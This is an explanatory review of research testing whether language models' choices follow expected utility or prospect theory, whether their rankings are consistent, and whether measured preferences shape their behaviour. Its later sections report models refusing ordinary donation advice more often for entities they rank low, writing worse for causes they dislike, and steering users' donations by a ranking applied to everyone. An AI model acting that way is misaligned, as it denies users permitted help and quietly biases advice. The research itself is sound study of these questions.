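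Tak and colleagues came closer to testing the theory itself. They measured the share of decisions that comply with the four axioms, and found that reasoning improves compliance. Some questions gave the model a clear goal, which makes compliance easier, while others left the goal open and tested only whether its answers were consistent with each other. A total over all four axioms can hide a serious failure on one of them, so a tester interested in independence should report the score for that axiom separately.

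They then examined Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, in more detail. It switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their average payoffs were equal. It took stated probabilities almost at face value, and its fitted utility for money was close to a straight line. It probably complies with independence because it calculates average payoffs, so its compliance doesn't show how it would trade off outcomes that have no price. Its risk attitude also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told it to feel fear, it refused almost every gamble.

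The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to one with unknown odds. A single such choice can fit expected utility, since the model may assign the unknown bet a chance below 50%. But suppose the unknown bet is on the colour of a ball drawn from a mixture of red and black balls, and the model prefers the known bet whichever colour wins. To fit expected utility, it would have to assign both colours a chance below 50%, which is impossible. Testers should therefore ask about both colours.

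### Expected utility against prospect theory

Several studies have fitted expected utility and prospect theory, or parts of them, to models' choices. Expected utility is a special case of prospect theory in which probabilities aren't distorted, so prospect theory can always fit the data at least as well. A fair comparison therefore has to use held-out choices or penalise the extra parameters.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports that versions of prospect theory best fit the choices of eight out of nine chat models, with a prediction accuracy of 73% to 95%. No theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick well. The models chose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles over gains and losses of up to £12. Five of them took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the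 average payoffs were equal, most models preferred the sure amount.

However, this experiment can't show that the models distort probabilities, because every gamble had 50-50 odds. A model that treats 50% as 45% would make the same choices between a sure gain and a gamble as a model that treats 50% correctly but has a slightly more curved utility function. The remaining difference, between gains and losses, was small. The models weighed losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as gains, compared with about 2 times for people. Expected utility theory can accommodate even this if outcomes are defined as gains or losses rather than final amounts of wealth.

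Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices six small open-weight models made between lotteries with varied probabilities, then tested how well each function predicted choices left out of the fitting. The value function from prospect theory was not the best predictor for any model.

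| Model | Best-fitting function | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Epstein–Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Constant relative risk aversion | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (base) | Constant relative risk aversion | 74.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Epstein–Zin | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Epstein–Zin | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | SAHA | 60.1% |

Constant relative risk aversion means that a chooser's attitude to a gamble stays the same if the chooser's wealth and the stakes grow in proportion. Epstein–Zin utility values a lottery as a whole instead of giving each prize its own utility. Wang and colleagues multiplied every utility by the stated probability, so they left out the distortion of probabilities that explains the common-ratio switch. They compared different shapes of utility function and didn't test prospect theory as a whole. They also warn against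 interpreting a fitted function that predicts poorly, and that warning applies to the bottom half of the table.

The parameters can be misleading even when the fit is excellent. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same choices. Both matched GPT-5.1's choices almost perfectly, but it gave small probabilities too much weight according to the first version and too little according to the second. For people's choices, the exponent of the value function was 0.87 in one version and 0.04 in the other. An exponent of 1 would make value proportional to money, so 0.87 describes mild risk aversion and 0.04 extreme risk aversion. Three pairs of gambles are too few to distinguish the two versions.

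*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether AI models take more risks when facing losses than when facing gains, a central prediction of prospect theory. Payne gave five models, two of them with reasoning, newly written scenarios about business, careers, sport and international crises. Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderate gamble and a large gamble, all with the same average payoff.

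The results depended heavily on the scenario. In a championship game, the models chose the large gamble 85.6% of the time when their team was behind and 0.8% of the time when the game was tied. In the career scenario the pattern reversed, and the models were more cautious when facing losses. Gains and losses had hardly any effect in a business merger scenario. When Payne gave two of the models the problem in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared.

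Expected utility could also explain the championship result. A team 15 points behind with two minutes left needs something unlikely to happen, while a level team needs only a small lead to win. If what matters is winning the title and not the number of points, taking more risk when behind is good strategy. The career result is harder to explain with either theory, because prospect theory predicts the opposite.

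This evidence does not settle which theory is better. Payoff maximisation, which is consistent with expected utility, describes the choices of the leading reasoning models well when the probabilities are explicit and one option has a higher average payoff. A decisive comparison would need many different probabilities, several prizes, and common-ratio pairs for which the two theories make different predictions.

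### Do reported probabilities match decisions?

If a medical assistant reports a 30% chance of heart disease, its decisions should make sense for someone who believes that figure. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test this without knowing the model's utilities.

The researchers tested models on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. A model read a patient's details and reported the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation with the same details, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers knew the true diagnosis but didn't reveal it. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning levels, on 200 cases per task with five repetitions.

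A consistent chooser uses a patient's details only to estimate p, the probability of disease. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing is better whenever 4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%. A different ratio would move the threshold, but any consistent chooser should treat two patients with the same probability alike, apart from random noise.

The first test therefore requires that, among patients to whom a model gives the same probability, its decisions provide no further information about who is ill. If it reports 30% for a whole group but diagnoses mostly those who turn out to have the disease, its decisions must use information that the 30% leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test.

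The size of the failure varied. Yamin and colleagues compared two predictions of the true diagnosis, one based on the reported probability alone and one that also used the decision. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% to 6% for the others. Only the average reductions for Llama and for GPT-5 at high reasoning were clearly above zero.

The second test is whether decisions move in the right direction as the reported probability rises. The researchers searched for any set of utilities under which the model shifts steadily towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six were compatible with a steady shift but didn't establish one, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed.

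Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when some noisy utility maximiser holding the reported beliefs could have made the same decisions. A chooser that follows prospect theory would also have to pass the first test, because its decisions depend on the patient only through the probability, so the failures on that test aren't specific to expected utility.

A model can fail the test without hiding its beliefs. It may round 27% and 33% to 30% in its reports while its decisions reflect the difference. Its reports may also vary randomly around a stable estimate, in which case the decision adds information because it is a second reading of that estimate. Averaging many reports for each patient and asking for more precise figures would show how much of the failure comes from imprecise reporting.

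### Why the findings conflict

Some apparent contradictions between studies arise because the studies used different gambles. When two options have the same average payoff, a payoff maximiser is indifferent, so the story or the order of the options can determine its choice. Payne's options all had equal average payoffs, while Ge and colleagues always made one option better on average. Reasoning models could therefore respond to context in Payne's study and still look like payoff maximisers in Ge and colleagues' study.

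Ties can also make a consistent model look unpredictable. Some of the choices that Wang and colleagues used were between lotteries with equal average payoffs. If half were, a model that always maximised average payoff and broke ties at random would be predictable only 75% of the time. This may help explain the low scores of the two models trained for reasoning, though DeepSeek-R1 Distill's 60.1% is too low for ties alone to explain.

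The answer format also matters. Ge and colleagues found that most conversational models came closer to payoff maximisation when they had to add a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompt asked for the letter before the explanation, so a model that followed this order couldn't have used the explanation to choose, and the request itself must have changed the answer. Marks and Vollberg also asked models to rate how gains and losses would feel. Small and large gains often got similar ratings when a model rated each amount in a separate prompt, but the ratings were nearly proportional to the money when it rated all the amounts together. Utilities estimated from the separate ratings would therefore predict much more risk aversion than the models showed in their choices.

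A model's choices over small stakes reveal little about its attitude to risk when stakes are large. Suppose an agent has $50,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. It would pay less than a cent to avoid an even bet on winning or losing $12, but about $6,700 to avoid one on $25,000. A model that ignores risk when stakes are small might still be cautious with someone's savings. All the stakes in these studies were also hypothetical.

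Finally, a model that has to infer probabilities from past payoffs can choose differently from one that is told them, even if it reasons well. In Ge and colleagues' third pair, the 20% chance of $4 is better on average than the 10% chance of $7. But if a model sees 20 random payoffs from each option, the worse option will have the higher total about 41% of the time. A tester should compare the model's choice with the payoffs it saw, and ask it separately to estimate the probabilities. Running common-ratio pairs both with stated probabilities and with payoff histories would then show whether a violation comes from the model's preferences or from its estimates.

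## Explaining inconsistent choices: noise, several rankings or changes of role

A model may make contradictory choices because it applies one ranking with a lot of random error, because it switches between several rankings, or because the tester's prompts put it in different roles. Averaging over many answers usually recovers the ranking if the cause is random error, but if the model switches rankings, the average may not describe any of the answers a user gets.

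### How consistent rankings add up to a cycle

Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often, which from best to worst are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The model therefore makes each of these choices two thirds of the time, and its majority choices form a cycle even though every answer came from a consistent ranking. The company board that votes in circles does so for the same reason, with each member holding one of the rankings.

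Economists face this problem when they pool answers from many people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, takes an example from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Perhaps chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But the same figures would result if nobody found any comparison hard and everyone had a fixed ranking:

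- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

In both experiments that Si reanalysed, differences between people explained the data better than difficult comparisons did.

Some patterns fit only one of the two explanations. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The mixture sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, above the limit of 1, so no set of consistent rankings can produce these figures. A single ranking can, if A and C are unusually hard to compare. The two-thirds cycle fits only the explanation with several rankings, because a single ranking can't produce it however hard the comparisons are.

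### Strong stochastic transitivity

Most fitted utility models make a stricter prediction, because the gap between the best and the worst of three outcomes is the largest. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 0.5, then

P(A, C) ≥ max(P(A, B), P(B, C)).

This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues tested it on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They used four tasks with 50 items each and asked about all 1,225 pairs in each. Two tasks had correct answers. They asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people should be sacrificed in a scenario with a runaway car. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. They presented each pair in both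 orders and labelled the options with random letters.

For every triple of items, they ordered the three by average win rate against all the others and calculated how far P(A, C) fell short of the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). In the earlier example of 80%, 60% and 55%, the shortfall is 25 percentage points. They then averaged the shortfalls across all triples, counting those that met the condition as zero.

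A consistent but noisy chooser would also show some shortfalls by chance. To estimate these, Chawla and colleagues used each model's data to simulate 1,000 sets of answers from such a chooser. Its probability of picking one item over another depended only on the gap between the items' average win rates, and never fell as the gap grew. The real model's average shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated chooser's in nearly every combination of model and task.

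They also repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of prompt and option order. The excess remained in all eight, so pooling them can't fully explain it. Its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

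### What the test rules out

The test by Chawla and colleagues is evidence against a single ranking only for some kinds of noise, although they conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices, however noisy it is. The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, and Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that this requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that every option's utility varies in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate variance for every outcome, so their model doesn't have to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

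Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Thurstone's formula then gives

P(A, B) = Φ(0.5 / √0.02) ≈ 0.9998,

P(B, C) = Φ(0.5 / √4.01) ≈ 0.60,

P(A, C) = Φ(1 / √4.01) ≈ 0.69.

The chooser picks A over B almost always but picks A over C only 69% of the time, a shortfall of 31 points. It still has one average utility for each outcome, and its preferences have no cycles. Its choices involving C are very erratic, as a model's might be when it doesn't understand an outcome well.

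The rejection counts against the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's model with equal variances, and any other model that uses the same curve to turn every utility gap into a probability. It doesn't count against the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted. A fair test of that model would use a weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires P(A, C) to be at least the smaller of the other two frequencies. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that choice models with normally distributed noise satisfy this condition. In the example, 69% is above 60%, so the condition holds.

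A real majority cycle would count against Mazeika and colleagues' model too, because with normal noise the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. It wouldn't rule out every model with one noisy utility per option. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of four dice:

- A has four sides marked 4 and two marked 0.
- B has a 3 on every side.
- C has two sides marked 6 and four marked 2.
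- D has three sides marked 5 and three marked 1.

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two thirds of the time, even though every roll is independent. The noise in a language model's choices seems unlikely to have such an odd shape, but the example shows that independent noise can produce a cycle of preferences if it isn't normally distributed.

The table shows which explanations allow each of five patterns of choice. "Several rankings" means the chooser follows one of its rankings exactly each time, and "hard pairs" means it has one ranking but finds some comparisons more difficult than the options' utilities would suggest.

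| A over B, B over C, A over C | Same noise for all | Separate normal noise | One ranking, hard pairs | Several rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60%, 86% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 99.98%, 60%, 69% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80%, 60%, 55% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 90%, 90%, 60% | No | No | Yes | No |
| 67%, 67%, 33% | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the last two rows distinguish hard pairs from several rankings. An average shortfall mixes all of the rows together, so a tester who wants to know which of these explains the inconsistent choices should look for such patterns.

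### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a language model contains many perspectives, each with its own consistent ranking. To test it, they combined up to five Bradley–Terry models:

P(x ≻ y) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^θₖ(x) / (e^θₖ(x) + e^θₖ(y)) ].

Here πₖ is the share of answers that come from ranking k, and θₖ(x) is the score of item x in that ranking. The researchers added αₖ, the probability that the model picks at random, because models sometimes write that they are picking at random.

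They summarised the shares as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ). This number is 2 if two rankings each account for half the answers, and about 1.4 if one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%. The table gives their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
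| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

Values near 5 are best read as "many", because the researchers allowed no more than five rankings. The procedure was also less accurate in simulations where the true number of rankings was five.

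Adding rankings always improves the fit to the same data, so Chawla and colleagues split the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and tested its predictions on the fifth. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most combinations of AI model and task, with or without the random-choice term. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas.

This is good evidence that one Bradley–Terry ranking leaves something out, but three things make it weaker evidence for several rankings.

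The researchers didn't compare the mixture with a Thurstonian model that has separate variances, which can also produce many of the violations. Fitting both models and comparing them on the same held-out pairs would be a much more direct test.

The number of rankings also doesn't track the violations closely. OLMo's answers about half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls, 7.7 points, but the fit found only one ranking. A single Bradley–Terry ranking can't produce violations, so something else must be causing them. For city populations, the fits found three or more rankings for two models, about three for another and two for a fourth, but the mixture did little or nothing to improve predictions of held-out answers.

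The researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all four prompts. The separate tests show that violations occur within a single prompt, but not how many rankings there are within one. If the comedian prompt changes which jokes a model picks, part of the apparent second ranking is an effect of the prompt.

### Are the rankings values?

The two factual tasks are a useful control because a belief about a city's population is not a value. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main fitted ranking placed it 41st of 50, and two other rankings, which together accounted for 41% of answers, placed it 3rd. Qwen 2.5 14B's rankings differed similarly on Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the results on moral dilemmas, where they think the rankings reflect different systems of value.

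Even if several rankings are needed to fit a model's choices, that alone doesn't show that the model holds several sets of values. Fitting DeepSeek's choices took about four rankings for half-lives and five for moral dilemmas, and fitting Qwen 2.5's took more for half-lives than for moral dilemmas. If partial knowledge can produce four rankings of isotopes, an unstable reading of the descriptions could presumably produce several rankings of people.

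It would help if each ranking expressed a recognisable principle. Human answers to the same moral dilemmas come closer to doing so. The largest component, with 59% of comparisons, favours saving children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, favours saving doctors, executives and other law-abiding, high-status people. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But Gemma 3 12B's rankings match neither and are hard to interpret. One of them favours sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a pushchair. A tester could also check whether a ranking predicts answers to new dilemmas that involve the same principle. A ranking that came from a confused reading of particular descriptions would be unlikely to predict them.

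### Changes of role and framing

A tester can set an AI system's role, but not a hidden ranking. Assigning roles can make choices within a single role less consistent, or it can give each role different preferences.

In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) used OpenAI's o1-mini to set up a plain agent, a biotechnology expert and an economist, which differed only in their instructions. Wen ran the budget test 100 times on each agent, with 25 budgets. The efficiency index, which is 1 when purchases are consistent, averaged 0.916 for the plain agent, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialised roles make decisions less rational.

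The fall in the index is large, but the count of GARP violations doesn't show the same pattern. It was 99 for the plain agent, 88 for the biotechnology expert and 100 for the economist. An index of 0.127 is also so low that the agent may have misread the prices or the answer format. The study covers only one model and two expert roles, so it gives a reason to test for an effect of role but not a reliable estimate of its size. Chen and colleagues had found hardly any effect from giving GPT-3.5 an age or a sex.

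The second effect has better evidence. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten open-weight models with the dictator game. In this game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the other player refuses, the first keeps everything, so a player who cares only about money should offer nothing.

Most models offered close to half, and the size of the sum made almost no difference. The role made a large difference for some models. When the researchers asked Mistral Small 3.1 to advise the first player, it recommended an offer of about 1%, but when they asked it to be that player, it offered about 44%. Llama 4 Scout went from 1% to about 45%. A tester who pooled these answers would find two sharply different preferences in one model, each stable within its role.

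A jump this large needn't come from a large change in utility. For offers up to half, the utility function that Cook and colleagues fitted is

v(p) = 1 − p − α(1 − 2p),

where p is the share offered and α is the player's dislike of getting more than the other person. Raising p by one point changes v by 2α − 1 points. If α is 0.4, the best offer is nothing, and if α is 0.6, the best offer is half. A small change in α around 0.5 therefore moves the offer all the way from one to the other.

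Framing had a similar effect. When the researchers described the same payoffs as a currency trader offering a discount to an institutional buyer, the two Llama 4 models offered nothing. Their choices under the two framings are inconsistent if an outcome is only the amount of money each side gets. But if sharing with a person and giving a discount to an institutional buyer count as different outcomes, one utility function can explain both choices. The same applies to the adviser, whose job is to serve the client.

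Personal descriptions mattered less. Cook and colleagues gave seven of the models 60 fictional identities with details such as age, occupation and home town. The identity and its position in the prompt together explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1% to 6% in the other six models'. A role that changes the model's task may therefore affect its choices much more than one that only changes its biographical details, though this comparison comes from one game.

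The researchers also changed the model's choices without changing the prompt. They collected pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the model "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable", and measured the average difference in the network's activations. This difference is a control vector, a list of numbers that can be added to the activations while the model runs. Adding it in one direction moved offers in the dictator game towards zero, and adding it in the other moved them towards half. They built the vector from the currency version, so its effect carried over to a differently worded problem. The experiment shows that something inside the network affects choices and that a developer can adjust it, whereas a probe only predicts choices.

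### The many-characters view

These results fit a broader theory, described by Ajayi and colleagues, that a language model learns many possible characters from its training text and takes on one or another during a conversation. Ajayi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that characters correspond to stable patterns inside the network. In one version of this theory, the base model holds all the characters, and later training selects the helpful assistant from among them.

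If that is right, a base model's answers should mix the rankings of many characters, while a trained model's answers should mostly follow one character's ranking. A prompt that assigns a new role should also bring out a different, internally consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues got very different rankings when they assigned a model the roles of different politicians, which gives this last prediction some support.

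The prediction about later training has less support. The only base model in Ajayi and colleagues' value-ladder test had the lowest score, but a base model may simply be worse at answering questions. All seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested had been through later training, yet the fits still found more than one ranking in most cases. Either the selection is incomplete or later training adds new perspectives. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it adds them, because developers train models on feedback from many people who may judge the same answer by different standards. Fitting a mixture to one model before and after this training would show whether its final ranking was already among the earlier ones.

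### A procedure for separating the causes

A tester can work from the narrowest setting outwards:

1. Fix one role, as Andrews recommends for each batch. To begin with, keep to one wording as well, and ask every question many times in both orders. Check for majority cycles and for violations of moderate and strong stochastic transitivity.
2. Keep the outcomes the same and repeat the test with other wordings, then with other roles.
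3. Fit one ranking to all the answers and a separate ranking to each role, and compare how well they predict held-out choices.
4. For each pair of outcomes, work out how much of the variation comes from the role.

For the last step, let pᵣ be the share of answers that pick x over y in role r, and let p be the average of these shares. Then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵣ(1 − pᵣ) + average of (pᵣ − p)².

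The left side is the total variance of a single answer when the role is picked at random. The first term on the right is the variance within roles, and the second is the variance between them. Suppose a model picks x 90% of the time in two roles and 30% of the time in a third. The average is 70%, so the total variance is 0.21. The variance within roles is 0.13 and the variance between them is 0.08, so the role accounts for 38% of the total. With 20 answers in each role, chance alone would produce a share of about 3% even if the role made no difference, so a small share is weak evidence that the role matters. The tester can split the variance within roles in the same way, into a part due to wording and a part that remains when the prompt is identical.

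If the three rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each belonged to a different role, this procedure would find no contradictions within any role but a cycle in the pooled answers, and all the variance would be between roles. It would then make sense to describe three sets of preferences and ask which role the system will have when people use it.

If the contradictions persist within one role and one wording, the tester has to distinguish noise from hidden rankings. Asking two questions in the same conversation can help. Suppose a model adopts a ranking at the start of each conversation, with ABC, BCA and CAB equally likely, and the tester asks it to choose between A and B, then between B and C. If it chooses B over A, it must be using BCA, so it will always choose B over C, but if it chooses A over B, it will choose B over C only half the time. With independent noise, it would choose B over C two thirds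 of the time whatever its first answer was. The first answer could still influence the second because both are in the same conversation. But a tendency to give transitive answers wouldn't explain the difference, since either answer to the second question is consistent with either answer to the first.

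## Checking whether measured preferences guide behaviour

A model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and never act on the ranking. For safety, the ranking matters mainly if it affects what the model does when it isn't being asked to rank anything. For example, a model that ranks lives in one country above lives in another is a much bigger problem if it also writes worse funding applications for hospitals in the second country.

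### Questions with open answers

Mazeika and colleagues took a first step away from forced choice by asking open questions, such as one about saving a painting from a museum fire. They matched each free answer to an option on a list, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Across models, this score correlated with MMLU accuracy at 0.87. The measure is strict, because naming the second-best painting counts as a miss. If a question had ten options, guessing would find the top one 10% of the time.

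However, a match doesn't show that the ranking produced the answer. A model might name the museum's most famous painting when asked the open question, and choose it over every other painting in paired comparisons, just because its training text mentions that painting most often.

Changing a model's ranking and checking whether its open answers follow would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues came close to this when they retrained Llama 3.1 8B to give the forced-choice answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open questions on which it named its top option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They take this as a sign that the retrained model still uses its utilities. But if the retraining barely changed how the model ranks paintings, for example, its open answers about them would go on matching that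 ranking whether or not one causes the other. A tester should therefore report separately the questions where the top option changed, since those test whether the open answers follow the ranking.

### Offering models an outcome they rank highly

People usually work harder for a result they care about. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do the same, using the rankings they had fitted for seven models.

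Each prompt described a writing competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that asked for the same piece of writing and differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Among political policies, for instance, GPT-5.4 mini ranked a ban on discrimination by sexual orientation and gender near the top and a total ban on abortion at the bottom.

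The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on the causes of technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. There were 75 pairs of texts for each combination of model, task and list of outcomes, or 8,400 in all. Three other language models judged which text in each pair was better, without seeing the outcomes. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the majority verdict counted.

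The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that the quality of the writing could change at all. In one, they added a plea for maximum effort to one of the two prompts. In another, they told the model that it was either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. In the third, they compared a harmful cause with a competition that had no sponsor, and excluded refusals.

| Text expected to differ | Compared with | Share of wins, without ties | 95% interval |
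|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" | "Skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-ranked outcome did so in none. The plea also made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average, compared with about 2 words for the high-ranked outcome.

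A small effect is still possible. The judges tied on 54% of the main pairs, so even at the top of the interval, the text for the high-ranked outcome would win about 25% of all pairs and the other text about 21%.

### Other explanations for the null result

The models wrote better when the prompt pleaded for effort, so the incentives' failure to help can't have been because the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman also took the texts that had lost to those written under the plea and compared them with texts written for high-ranked outcomes, which won only 48.6% of the time.

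A ceiling on performance is a more serious problem for some of the additional checks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% of the problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none. Strong urging didn't raise their scores either, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence about their preferences.

The models may also have doubted that an essay competition would save 1,000 lives. The harmful causes changed the writing, so the models didn't ignore the sponsor. But this only partly answers the objection, because a model trained not to help with bioweapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes the offer. There is better evidence from a version of the essay task in which the models reasoned before writing. They rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning, and the high-ranked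 outcomes still made no difference. A tester could check for doubt directly by showing a model the same prompt in a separate conversation and asking how likely the sponsor is to pay.

Larger gaps in utility did not have larger effects on average, though they should have if the incentives were too weak. Each extra unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The only hint of an effect was in the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps, where the high-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. That excess came entirely from the political policies, and seems to reflect worse writing for policies the models ranked very low rather than better writing for those they ranked high. Like the results for harmful causes, it suggests that models may make less effort when they object to something, even if they don't work harder for what they favour.

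Expected utility theory makes definite predictions about this experiment. Suppose effort e gives a probability q(e) of winning and has a cost c(e), and the sponsor's outcome would add v to the model's utility. A maximiser chooses e to make

q(e)v − c(e)

as large as possible. If effort costs nothing and v is positive, it does its best for every outcome, even a low-ranked one such as saving a single jellyfish, and a plea for effort changes nothing. If effort is costly, it works harder when v is larger. If v is negative, as it may be for a policy at the bottom of the ranking, it tries to lose. The average results don't fit any of these cases.

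Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't reveal desires that motivate a model, and that rankings that look misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for the effort models put into writing, but the second depends on what else a ranking might influence. Developers train assistants to give every user work of similar quality, which could stop preferences from affecting effort without stopping them from affecting judgements.

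### Advice, refusals and task performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a model's preference ranking can predict some kinds of behaviour but not others. They tested five leading models from two developers, which they didn't name. They first obtained each model's ranking of 72 entities a user might donate to, then observed the model in separate conversations so that the ranking couldn't prompt the behaviour.

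All five models gave advice that matched their preferences. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the model's own. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When they refused, three of the models said that the donation was a personal decision in 96–99% of cases involving the entities they ranked highest, but in 51–61% of cases involving the lowest, where they more often said that they had to stay neutral.

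The models' preferences had little measurable effect on their task performance. Slama and colleagues asked models to answer reading questions for a user in a competition whose winnings would go to one of the entities. Two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the money would go to an entity they preferred. One was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. The researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance on longer tasks that required tool use.

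The correlations in the donation result are less surprising than they look, because asking a model "Which should I donate to?" is close to asking it "Which do you prefer?". The prompt also said the user understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the model to give its own opinion. Even so, the advice could change where people donate, and a user wouldn't know that it followed a ranking the model applies to everyone.

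The refusals are stronger evidence of an effect beyond the original question, because nobody asked the models to treat the entities differently. But the ranking may not cause the refusals, since training that makes a model wary of controversial organisations could both lower those organisations' rank and make the model more reluctant to discuss them.

The two studies suggest that a measured ranking is most useful for predicting behaviour on tasks where the model evaluates something, such as advising, recommending or screening. The ranking poorly predicts how hard the model will work.

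Even when models choose between outcomes, their rankings may not carry over from one setting to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard one-off questions with those inferred from play in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff when answering questions than when playing the games. Every model also gave the environment a high weight in the questions and a much lower one in the games. Someone who wants to know how an agent will negotiate should therefore measure its preferences in negotiations.

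### Working back from decisions to preferences

A tester can also start with the decisions a system will make in use and infer the preferences that would explain them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, with the same models and diagnostic tasks as in their study of whether reported probabilities match decisions.

They again used each model's reported probability of disease, p, and its separate decision to diagnose, rule out or defer. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed disease costs M and deferring costs D. The expected costs are then:

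- (1 − p)F for diagnosing the disease
- pM for ruling it out
- D for deferring

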